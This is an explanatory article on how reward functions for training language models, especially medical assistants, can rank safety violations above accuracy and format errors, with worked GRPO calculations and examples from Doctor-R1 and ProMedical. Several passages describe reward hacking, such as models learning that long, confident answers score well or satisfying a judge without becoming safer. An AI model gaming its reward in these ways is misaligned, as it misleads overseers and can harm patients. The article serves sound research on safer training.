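# Reward functions that rank safety violations above accuracy and format errors in language models

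## What a reward function is and why errors are ranked

A reward function is a rule that gives a language model's answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. An answer can contain several kinds of error at once, so the designer has to decide how much each kind lowers the score. Some designers now sort errors into tiers, so that an unsafe or invented statement lowers the score more than a missing detail or a broken format.

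Suppose a person taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to do about a sore knee and wants the answer under three headings. One answer uses the headings, covers likely causes, exercises and warning signs, and recommends a full course of ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. Another has no headings and only advises, in two sentences, avoiding ibuprofen and asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Almost anyone would want the person to get the short answer, but a reward function that adds up points for completeness, clarity and structure can easily score the long one higher.

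### How a reward trains a model

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every answer it might write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, starts with the example of a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first, the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, although nobody programmed that behaviour.

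For language models the loop is usually simpler. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and the answer gets a single score. The update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Trainers often add a separate term that keeps the model close to where it started. If the bleeding risk doesn't affect the score, this stage of training can't correct it.

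The reward can come from a fixed rule. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program can extract the final figure, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. Unit tests do the same for code, and a program can just as easily check that an answer has three required headings. Such rules take little compute and are consistent, but nobody has an equally simple program for detecting advice that could hurt the reader.

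A learned reward model covers qualities that no simple program can check. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to score the preferred one higher. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ squeezes their difference into the range from 0 to 1. The label records which answer won and leaves out why. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, a medical training framework, argue that models trained on such labels can end up confusing safety with fluent writing.

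Most of the medical designs instead use a judge model, which is a general language model instructed to grade, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade whole interviews between a model and a simulated patient. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a medical consultation model from the open model Qwen3-8B and used another copy of Qwen3-8B to grade each turn.

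Language models used as judges sometimes mislabel answers. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label answers against their rubrics, its labels matched those of human experts 93.2% of the time. Such errors matter more for a tiered reward than for a plain average, because a single missed violation can move an answer from the bottom of the scale to the top.

### From rewards to advantages

Most of these systems turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the scorer grades each one. Training then looks at how far each answer lies above or below its group. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

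$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, and some safety work uses groups of four.

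Older methods in this family train a second network to predict how well an answer ought to do. GRPO uses the group mean in its place, which saves memory. It also has consequences for anyone trying to penalise serious errors:

- Only differences within the group count. If all four answers recommend ibuprofen and all four lose three points for it, the mean drops by three as well and every advantage stays the same. The penalty does nothing until the model happens to write at least one answer without the error.
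- Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer normally gets the same advantage. When the long knee answer wins its group, training reinforces the ibuprofen sentence along with the good advice about exercises.
- The standard deviation rescales everything. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and that one variant drops the division for this reason. The division also limits what a very large penalty can achieve.

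Tiers are possible only because the size of the reward still matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO did better on the two mathematics benchmarks tested, which the paper attributes to GRPO treating answers differently depending on how good or bad they are. A designer who wants the model to avoid a drug interaction more strongly than a missing heading needs a method that makes this kind of distinction.

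### The kinds of error

Five kinds of error come up again and again in these designs.

- Unsafe content is advice or information that could hurt someone who acts on it, such as ibuprofen for the person on warfarin.
- A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact without support in its sources, the conversation or reality. A typical medical case is a summary recording that the patient denied chest pain when nobody had asked.
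- A wrong answer is a mistake on a question that has a right one, such as an incorrect diagnosis.
- An omission leaves out something the answer should contain. Coverage is the matching measure: how much of the required content is there.
- A format error breaks the required structure, for example with a missing tag or a tool call that the software cannot read.

These categories overlap. An invented dose is both a hallucination and a wrong answer, and it may well be unsafe too. Omissions are especially hard to place, because leaving out the warning signs of a blood clot is far worse than leaving out a stretching exercise. Schmidgall and colleagues found that even their trained model skipped at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews. They point out that an output filter cannot catch this failure, because the output contains no harmful text.

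Their reward function subtracts 3.0 points for recommending a treatment that the patient's condition rules out, 2.0 for a hallucination, 1.5 for missing a critical question, and 0.5 for a tool call that the software cannot parse. That is roughly the order most people would expect, but giving a treatment plan too early in the interview carries the same penalty as a hallucination. Penalties for parsing failures also add up, so six unreadable tool calls lose as many points as one contraindicated treatment. Among safety failures, only the worst in each of two groups counts.

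Papers define the tiers differently, and they differ most on where to put hallucination. Geng and colleagues put severe hallucinations in their safety category, along with toxic advice. Schmidgall and colleagues also treat hallucination as a critical safety failure, but penalize it less than a contraindicated treatment. Lai and colleagues have no separate category for hallucination. They grade the factual accuracy of medical statements apart from safety, and penalize accuracy failures less than safety failures. The same invented lab value could therefore count as a safety failure in one system and an accuracy failure in another, so improvements in "safety" reported in different papers may not cover the same errors.

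### Why an average can reward a dangerous answer

The obvious way to combine several qualities is to grade each one and take the average. Lai and colleagues grade eight, among them safety, reasoning, completeness and empathy. Their actual weights are unequal, but equal weights make the problem easy to see. Suppose each quality gets a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 on safety and 1 on the other seven gets

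$$\frac{0 + 7 \times 1}{8} = 0.875.$$

A safe answer that scores 0.8 on every quality gets 0.8 overall and loses to the dangerous answer. Raising its safety score to a perfect 1 brings it only to 0.825. To win, it would need that perfect safety score and an average above 0.857 on the other qualities. The thin, badly formatted answer about paracetamol falls short of that average. Adding more qualities makes the problem worse, since the dangerous answer gets 0.95 when there are twenty.

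If GRPO is applied to a group of four answers with rewards of 0.875, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.525, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.143, which gives advantages of about +1.23, +0.70, −0.70 and −1.23. The dangerous answer has the largest advantage, so training reinforces it most, while the safe answers with modest scores become less likely.

Lai and colleagues call this an "averaging-out" effect, and Geng and colleagues similarly object that scoring schemes that subtract points for harm can lead training to trade safety for usefulness. This doesn't always happen. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an unweighted average of politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, so an answer with a safety score of zero could still reach 0.75. Yet their smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, more than any of its other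 three scores.

This is probably because their prompts were attempts to draw out harmful answers, and safety was where the untrained model scored lowest and had the most room to improve. The same reward model also did the final grading, so the result shows that training raised the score but is weaker evidence that the answers became safer. Averaging causes problems when some answers in a group are safer but worse in other ways, as with the two knee answers.

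A heavier weight on safety helps, but if safety is scored 0 or 1, it needs more than half of the total weight to guarantee that the worst safe answer scores higher than the best unsafe one. A weight that large in effect ranks safety above all the other criteria combined.

### Four ways to build an order

Designers have built the ranking into the reward in four main ways:

- A large penalty subtracts a fixed amount when the scorer detects a serious error, as in the psychiatric interviews of Schmidgall and colleagues.
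- An override throws away the rest of the score after a serious failure and puts a fixed negative number in its place, as Lai and colleagues do.
- A strict ranking compares answers on safety first and looks at their other qualities only when safety is tied, which is the rule Geng and colleagues use to decide which of two answers is better.
- A gate multiplies the rest of the reward by a safety score, so that a severe violation brings the total to zero, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, do at OpenAI.

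All four depend on a scorer that recognises the serious error, and training pushes the model towards whatever the scorer rewards, even when the scorer is wrong. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. In Lambert's example, a model learns that long, confident-sounding answers score well, so it writes more of them, and its score rises although the answers are no more helpful.

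## A safety failure that overrides the score in Doctor-R1

Doctor-R1 is a medical model that interviews a patient for up to ten turns and then gives a diagnosis and advice. A group at Tsinghua University released it in October 2025. Its reward uses an override, or veto, that gives a turn −1.0 if the judge model finds it unsafe, however accurate, complete and kind the turn was otherwise.

### The reward for each turn

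The judge reads the model's reasoning and its reply, and gives each turn eight scores from −5 to +5. Lai and colleagues then turn these into one number:

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if } S_{\text{safety}} < 0 \\ -0.75 & \text{otherwise, if } S_{\text{reasoning}} < 0 \text{ or } S_{\text{accuracy}} < 0 \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5 \sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The failure threshold is 0, so any negative safety score triggers the veto. In the weighted sum, safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each have a weight of 1.0, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to a reference doctor's reply 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The weights add up to 6.2, and the sum is divided by 5 × 6.2 = 31, so a turn with eight perfect scores gets a reward of 1.

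Lai and colleagues rejected a plain weighted sum because of the averaging problem, which two of their logged failures illustrate. In one, a patient with a month of bronchitis mentioned over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The model's questions covered humidifiers and chest tightness but not which medicines the patient meant. The judge gave the turn 4 for accuracy, 3 for reasoning and −2 for safety. The weighted sum would have been about +0.33, but the veto reduced the reward to −1.0. In the other, a patient had severe pain from a slipped disc. The model's questions covered numbness and weakness but not bladder or bowel problems, which can point to an emergency. The weighted sum would have given that turn about +0.30. Both failures are omissions, which Lai and colleagues describe as the most common kind in their logs.

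A tiered reward enforces its ranking only if the worst acceptable answer scores above the best answer containing a violation. Doctor-R1 meets this dominance condition within a single turn. A turn that avoids both penalties has at least 0 for safety, reasoning and accuracy. If it gets −5 for everything else, its reward is −16/31, or about −0.52, which is still above −0.75. A cold and unhelpful turn therefore scores higher than any turn with unsound reasoning or false medical claims, and any unsafe turn scores lower than both.

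The guarantee is weaker over a whole conversation than in a single turn. Lai and colleagues state that training aims to maximize cumulative reward. If that reward is the sum of the turn scores, a conversation with one vetoed turn at −1 and nine turns at 0.7 scores 5.3, while one with ten safe turns at 0.5 scores 5.0.

The final diagnosis earns a separate reward of 1.0 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a dangerous misdiagnosis earns the same 0 as an irrelevant one. The veto can still penalize the turn that contains the misdiagnosis, because the judge's instructions list an incorrect diagnosis among the reasons for a safety score of −5.

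The same instructions also list recommending specific medications as a safety failure. Read literally, they would give −1.0 to a model that told the person on warfarin to take paracetamol for the sore knee. The order of the tiers is clear, but much of the veto's effect depends on this one line of the judge's prompt.

### What GRPO does to the penalty

Doctor-R1 learns through GRPO. (The formula that Lai and colleagues print for GRPO isn't the standard one. It contains only rewards and no probabilities from the policy, so it could not train a model as written.) With the standard formula, groups of four come out like this:

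| Rewards in the group | Advantages | Gap between the answers at 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 1.79 |
| −1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | −1.72, +0.44, +0.57, +0.71 | 0.27 |
| −10, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | −1.73, +0.56, +0.58, +0.60 | 0.04 |

Making the penalty ten times larger barely changes the push against the unsafe answer. The outlier raises the standard deviation along with its own distance from the mean, and in a group of four no advantage can go beyond √3, or about 1.73. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general formula for rewards with only two values. If a share $p$ of the answers is good, each bad answer gets

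$$A_{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

whatever the two values are. With three good answers out of four, that is −√3. Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, and the bound that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives for that version works out at 1.5 for four answers. A bigger group raises the ceiling, to about 7.9 for 64 answers under the standard formula.

The unsafe answer also gets a penalty not much larger than that of a mediocre safe answer. In the first group of the table, the safe answer that scores 0.5 gets −1.34, and the veto makes that penalty only about 1.3 times as large.

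A larger penalty does change how training treats the safe answers. The squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of answers, as *TRiMS* (2026) shows for right-or-wrong rewards. In the group with the −1, the unsafe answer accounts for 2.97 of the total of 4, leaving 1.03 for the other three. Training then hardly distinguishes a good safe answer from a mediocre one, and it reinforces the answer at 0.6, which it would have discouraged in a group without a violation.

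A designer who ranks safety first may not consider it a flaw that a violation uses up most of the signal. The problem also matters less as training goes on and violations become rarer. If one answer in ten is unsafe, about 34% of groups of four contain at least one violation. At one in a hundred, about 4% do, and the model can learn the finer differences from nearly all groups. The problem mainly affects early training and difficult prompts.

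The veto may provide no training signal on prompts where the model always does something dangerous, which is where a designer would most want the penalty to work. If all four answers get −1.0, every advantage is zero. Unlike a subtracted penalty, the veto also hides other differences between the answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same zero advantages in groups where every answer is correct.

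If three answers get −1.0 and the fourth gets −0.75 for a false medical claim, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect answer would have got in its place. Moving from dangerous to inaccurate answers may be a reasonable first step, but the size of the advantage does not reflect how good the answer is. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes a similar effect in agents trained with GRPO, where a reward term too small to matter in the total can dominate the advantages when every attempt fails.

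### The cliff at the threshold

The reward drops sharply when the judge's safety score falls below zero, but how far below makes no difference. If the judge had given the bronchitis turn 0 for safety instead of −2, the reward would have been about +0.39. At −1, it would have been −1.0, the same as at −2. Going from 0 to −1 therefore lowers the reward by about 1.39, while a one-point change in safety changes the weighted sum by only about 0.03.

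The reward is the same for any safety score from −1 to −5. In another logged case, a patient asked whether one brand of throat granules could replace another, and the model reasoned from a history of rhinitis and from medicines that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The judge gave this turn −3 for safety and −5 for reasoning, and the weighted sum would have been about −0.73. The turn received −1.0 instead, the same reward as the bronchitis turn, in which the model left out a question it could still have asked a moment later.

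There is a good argument for a sharp drop in reward when an answer is unsafe, because a gradual penalty would let a model make up for a slightly unsafe answer with a little more warmth or detail, which the veto is meant to prevent. But ranking safety first doesn't require giving every unsafe turn the same penalty. If the reward fell from −0.8 at a safety score of −1 to −1.0 at a score of −5, every unsafe turn would still rank below every inaccurate one, and the less dangerous of two unsafe turns would earn a higher reward.

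*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) suggests that a graded safety reward is useful. It trained chat models with GRPO, using a judge's probability estimate as the safety reward. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this lowered the attack success rate to 4.0% and 15.3% in two runs on a Llama model. All 15 Llama checkpoints lost to the untrained model in a test of general helpfulness, but adding a helpfulness reward reversed this. Converting the same judge's output to a yes or no weakened the safety improvement. This is less of a problem for Doctor-R1 than for a pure yes-or-no reward, because Doctor-R1's reward is still graded above the threshold.

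A driving experiment gives a more direct comparison of hard and soft rules. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model to plan routes on a benchmark whose score drops to zero after any at-fault collision or departure from the drivable area. They compared three ways of rewarding it, and on real scenes the benchmark score changed as follows:

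- Training on the benchmark score itself lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612.
- Training on an equally weighted sum of safety and driving quality lowered it to 0.445, or to 0.490 with each part normalized separately.
- Their own method raised it to 0.774. It sets a target of at most 1% for each kind of violation, increases the weight on that violation while the model exceeds the target, and relaxes the weight afterwards.

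Girgis and colleagues attribute the hard rule's poor result to the loss of signal whenever a plan breaks any constraint. The hard rule did worse than a penalty that adapts to how often the violation happens, but much better than the equally weighted sum, which supports Lai and colleagues' choice of a veto over an average. Driving plans are very different from medical conversations, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over.

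### Normalizing the rewards separately

Several papers of 2026 trace part of the problem to the order of operations. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards up and then normalizes the total, so whichever part varies most within the group dominates. *Two is better than one* (2026) found this with two rewards for mathematical reasoning, where normalizing them separately held accuracy at its peak while the combined version drifted down. Girgis and colleagues give the exact distortion. If a component has weight $\lambda_k$, its effective weight in the group is

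$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's own standard deviation in the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the combined reward. The weight that the designer wrote down is thus different in every group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from Nvidia whose full name is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalize each reward within the group first and only then add up the results:

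$$A = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + \dots + w_n A_n.$$

GDPO then normalizes the totals across the whole batch to keep their scale stable. The simplest example has two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Under ordinary GRPO, an answer that earns both rewards beats an answer that earns neither by the same margin as an answer that earns only one would. Under GDPO, earning both gives twice the margin of earning one.

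This would help Doctor-R1 tell safe answers apart, but it can undo the ranking. Suppose the unsafe answer in a group of four is also the best written, with a quality score of 0.9, and training normalizes safety (0 or 1) and quality separately:

| Answer | Safety advantage | Quality advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, quality 0.9 | −1.73 | +1.34 | −0.39 |
| Safe, quality 0.6 | +0.58 | −1.34 | −0.76 |
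| Safe, quality 0.7 | +0.58 | −0.45 | +0.13 |
| Safe, quality 0.8 | +0.58 | +0.45 | +1.02 |

The gap between the safe answers at 0.6 and 0.8 is again 1.79, but training now discourages the mediocre safe answer more than the unsafe one. This is the averaging problem, occurring one step later in the calculation. If two quality rewards followed this pattern, the unsafe answer would end at +0.95 and training would reinforce it. A safety weight of about 1.2 is enough to restore the order in the group shown, but the weight needed grows with each quality the designer adds.

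Liu and colleagues offer a remedy that they developed for a different purpose. They trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly, and found that the models learned brevity first because it was easier. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, but giving the length reward only to correct answers worked. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

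Applying the same rule to the table above would give quality points only to safe answers. The unsafe answer's total would fall to −3.42, and all three safe answers would have positive totals. The gap between the safe answers at 0.6 and 0.8 would be 0.64, smaller than under plain GDPO.

The results for separate normalization itself are mostly good:

- On a test of tool calling, Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% with ordinary GRPO, averaged over five runs.
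- On AIME, before they tied length to correctness, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO.
- Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which looks like a simpler fix, gave a model that never produced the correct format.
- Girgis and colleagues also normalize separately, but adjust the weights during training. On school mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right, against 76.8% for GDPO, which had cut its answers to about half the length.

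None of these four tests included a safety reward. Separate normalization preserves information that ordinary GRPO loses, but the last result suggests it can't protect the most important goal by itself.

Normalizing each reward separately lets a model learn from some groups of answers that would otherwise give no training signal. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trained a model to classify unsafe behaviour by AI agents, with separate rewards for identifying the failure, the harm and the source of the risk. It keeps every group in which at least one of the three rewards varies, even if the totals are equal. If all the answers in a group fail in the same way on every reward, separate normalization still gives no training signal.

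*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves that problem by applying the veto after normalization. The model talks to a simulated dementia patient, and a judge checks the whole conversation once for violations such as coercion or unsafe permission. If the judge finds one, every turn gets a fixed advantage of −λ; otherwise, each turn keeps the advantage it earned for performance. When all the conversations in a group contain a violation, they all get −λ, so training makes all of them less likely. High rewards on later turns also can't offset an earlier violation, as they could if Doctor-R1 added up its turns.

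Song and colleagues write that an unsafe conversation always ranks below every safe one in its group, but this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5. Their performance advantage is the sum of five rankings, each between −1 and +1, so a safe but very poor conversation can score as low as −5. The method also penalizes the good turns of an unsafe conversation as heavily as the bad one, which Doctor-R1 avoids by judging each turn. Song and colleagues report that their model outperformed competitive baselines, but it differs from them in several ways, including rewards taken directly from changes in the patient's distress, so the position of the veto may not be the reason.

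### What the experiments found

Lai and colleagues tested Doctor-R1 on 500 English cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. The starting model scored 25.13 and the finished system scored 36.29. Without the reward for each turn, the score was 32.61. This comparison can't isolate the veto's effect, because removing that reward also removes the eight graded qualities.

Rewarding individual turns probably helps for reasons unrelated to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could improve or degrade a clinical agent depending on the reward, and that an agent could raise its average score by asking fewer questions. It recommends rewarding useful intermediate decisions as well as the final action.

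A smaller experiment in an appendix to the Doctor-R1 paper does isolate the veto. Lai and colleagues trained one version with the plain weighted sum and another with the veto but no weight on empathy and humility, keeping the other settings the same:

| Reward used in training | Emergency referrals | Safety violations | Communication | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 54.44 | 0.80% | 47.16 | 4.39 |
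| Weighted sum without veto | 52.72 | 1.80% | 46.86 | 4.19 |
| Veto, no weight on empathy and humility | 54.31 | 1.00% | 39.40 | 3.88 |
| No reward for each turn | 52.21 | 1.80% | 39.05 | 3.82 |

The first and third columns are HealthBench scores. A safety violation is a response to which Lai and colleagues' own evaluator gave a negative safety score, the same condition that sets off the veto in training. The veto cut such violations by 56%. (The paper speaks of a 125% reduction, but that is the size of the increase when the veto is removed.)

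This is the best evidence that the veto works, and it is fairly weak. If each of the 500 cases produced one response, the rates correspond to four violations with the veto and nine without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison also uses the training judge's own criterion, and a model can learn to avoid what that judge penalizes without becoming safer. The emergency referral score is more independent because GPT-4.1 graded it, but it was only 1.7 points higher with the veto.

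The plain weighted sum had the same violation rate as no turn reward, even though safety was among its most heavily weighted qualities. This would be expected if scores on other qualities were offsetting safety failures. The communication score hardly changed without the veto, but fell by almost eight points without the weights on empathy and humility. Most of the HealthBench gain from rewarding each turn therefore seems to come from the ordinary weighted scores.

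Two licensed physicians also rated the finished system, using 80 sampled conversations. They gave Doctor-R1 an average of 4.30 out of 5, nearly equal to the 4.31 for Baichuan-M2, a medical model four times its size, and above the 4.03 for GPT-5. On safety alone, Doctor-R1 scored highest at 4.20, ahead of Baichuan-M2 at 4.00 and GPT-5 at 3.89. On medical accuracy, it scored 4.00, below Baichuan-M2's 4.50. The physicians did not rate a version without the veto, so their scores do not isolate the veto's effect.

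Lai and colleagues also checked the judge against physicians' scores on 40 cases. The judge ranked the four models by average safety in the same order as the physicians did, but the overall rank correlation between its scores and theirs was only a little above 0.24. A veto also requires the judge to be right about whether a particular turn falls below zero, and Lai and colleagues do not report how often it is.

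## Strict ranking with safety first in ProMedical

Doctor-R1's judge grades every turn on the same eight qualities. ProMedical, which the healthcare arm of the Chinese company iFlytek released in April 2026, uses a separate rubric for each question and ranks answers by safety first. GRPO requires a numerical reward, so Geng and colleagues also convert the ranking into one, with a fixed penalty for each violation. This reward keeps the most important part of the ranking, but a model can still benefit from risking safety violations.

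### Three scores and one order

An answer gets three scores:

- Proficiency, $S_1$, is a weighted sum over the criteria for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. The weights add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.
- Excellence, $S_2$, is the number of bonus criteria that the answer meets, such as empathy or a warning about a risk the user didn't ask about.
- The safety score, $S_3$, is the number of violations, which include severe hallucinations, toxic advice and posing as a doctor.

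Geng and colleagues compare answers lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. The answer with fewer violations wins. If both have the same number, the more proficient answer wins, and if proficiency is also tied, the answer with greater excellence wins.

One case in ProMedical concerns a couple who had lost a pregnancy to a severe malformation and now had new blood test results. Both answers interpreted the results correctly. The first explained that the test couldn't rule out that kind of malformation and pointed to a later ultrasound scan. The second was warmer, but in it the model claimed more than 15 years' experience with such reports. This counts as impersonation under the rubric, so the first answer ranks higher, however comforting the second is. The same rule would rank the thin answer about paracetamol above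 the thorough one that recommends ibuprofen.

Counting violations ignores how serious they are. An answer that invents a medical career and states a diagnosis too firmly has two violations, so it would rank below an answer whose only violation is recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. The graded penalties of Schmidgall and colleagues avoid this problem.

### The dominance condition

For training, Geng and colleagues combine the scores into

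$$r = \operatorname{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3.$$

The clip function keeps the first part, here called the utility, between 0 and $1+\beta$. Each bonus is worth $\alpha$, and $\beta$ leaves room for bonuses on top of perfect proficiency. Each violation subtracts $\lambda$, which must be at least $1+\beta$. Geng and colleagues don't publish the values they used.

The condition on $\lambda$ comes from comparing the two extreme cases:

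1. The worst safe answer has a utility of 0 and no violations, so its reward is 0.
2. The best answer with one violation has a utility of $1+\beta$, so its reward is $1+\beta-\lambda$.
3. The safe answer scores higher only if $0 > 1+\beta-\lambda$, which means $\lambda > 1+\beta$.

The same inequality ranks every answer with $k$ violations above every answer with $k+1$. The worst answer with $k$ violations gets $-k\lambda$ and the best with $k+1$ gets $1+\beta-(k+1)\lambda$, so the gap between them is $\lambda-(1+\beta)$ for every $k$.

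The published condition also allows $\lambda$ to equal $1+\beta$, and the guarantee fails in that case. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, a perfect answer with one violation gets $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, the same as a safe but worthless answer, so GRPO would give the two the same advantage. This is a small flaw, since a penalty of 1.21 removes the tie and few answers will reach the maximum utility.

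The reward used in training gives strict priority only to safety, so bonuses can outweigh proficiency. Suppose each bonus is worth 0.1. An answer with a proficiency of 0.9 and no bonuses gets 0.9, while one with a proficiency of 0.8 and two bonuses gets 1.0. The second answer scores higher even though the lexicographic rule ranks it below the first.

### Why the ranking does not forbid risk

The dominance condition compares finished answers. A model in training is adjusting how often it does things whose results vary. It might start giving exact doses instead of telling people to check the packet. Suppose this makes an answer more complete and adds 0.3 to its utility, but the dose is sometimes dangerously wrong. If that happens with probability $p$ and the penalty is 1.2, the expected change in reward is

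$$0.3 - 1.2p,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 25%. A model that gives a dangerous dose one time in five therefore earns more on average than one that never gives a dose, although every dangerous answer ranks below every safe one. In general, a step that adds $\Delta$ to the utility pays off if it causes a violation less often than $\Delta/\lambda$. To discourage the doses at a risk of one in a thousand, the penalty would have to be 300.

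Even a penalty of that size would achieve little, because GRPO cancels most of it, as it does in Doctor-R1. ProMedical's training uses groups of eight answers. Suppose four of them give a dose, four don't, and they are otherwise equally good. If all four doses are fine, the answers that give them each get an advantage of +1. With an extremely large penalty, their average advantage is −0.38 if one dose is dangerous, −0.58 if two are, −0.77 if three are and −1 if all four are. Averaged over these outcomes by probability, training still favours giving doses as long as $p$ is below about 25%. With a penalty of 1.2, the limit is about 34%. Real answers also differ in other ways, which would weaken the signal in favour of the doses and probably lower both limits.

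Geng and colleagues describe their condition on $\lambda$ as "enforcing a hard constraint on harm". That is true of the order of finished answers but not of the model's behaviour. A hard constraint would rule out any policy that causes violations, whereas under a finite penalty, large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh them. One appendix figure shows a penalty of $-\infty$, which would be a hard constraint but would make training impossible. A language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so every policy would have an expected reward of $-\infty$ and none would be better than another.

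### Ranking policies instead of answers

An older method applies the lexicographic order to the averages. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policies with the highest expected value of the most important reward, and use the next reward only to choose among those. If safety comes first, the model that gives doses loses at any risk above zero, despite the extra 0.3, because the model that gives none has fewer expected violations.

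Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to such a policy, but under conditions that are strict even for small problems. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The algorithm also treats nearly equal values as ties, and the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest real difference between the values of two actions, which the designer usually can't know in advance. Their version for neural networks improves the second reward while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level already reached, and it has only the guarantees of the underlying training method. None of the proofs limits violations during learning.

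They tested the method in three simple simulations, and two of the results show what strict priority can lead to:

- In a grid with dangerous squares, a random push moved the agent 10% of the time. The safest algorithm was one of theirs, and it never earned any reward for reaching the goal. Two others of theirs were less safe but earned the most reward of all the constrained methods.
- At a busy road junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet they all learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second goal when the first is too hard. Someone who put safety first might prefer it to stop.

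The first result suggests that if a medical chatbot has the fewest expected violations when it refuses every question, a strict ranking of policies would select refusal, and helpfulness would affect only how the model refuses. A larger tolerance avoids this but allows some risk. Later research on the idea includes *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### A limit on average harm

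In constrained training, the designer sets how much harm is acceptable, and training maximizes helpfulness within that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One network learned a helpfulness reward $R$ from these labels, and another learned a cost $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

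Dai and colleagues first write down the goal that ProMedical's "hard constraint" suggests, which is to maximize the expected reward while keeping $C \le 0$ for every answer the model might write. They then give it up because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it, and limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

The designer makes the limit stricter by raising $d$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for relaxing the goal, which is that the original version requires every possible response to have a cost below zero.

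Training then alternates between two steps. It updates the model to raise $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$, and it adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which works as the price of harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, uses the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \eta\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $J_C$ is the estimated average cost relative to the limit. When the model is too harmful, $J_C$ is positive and the price rises. When it is within the limit, the price falls.

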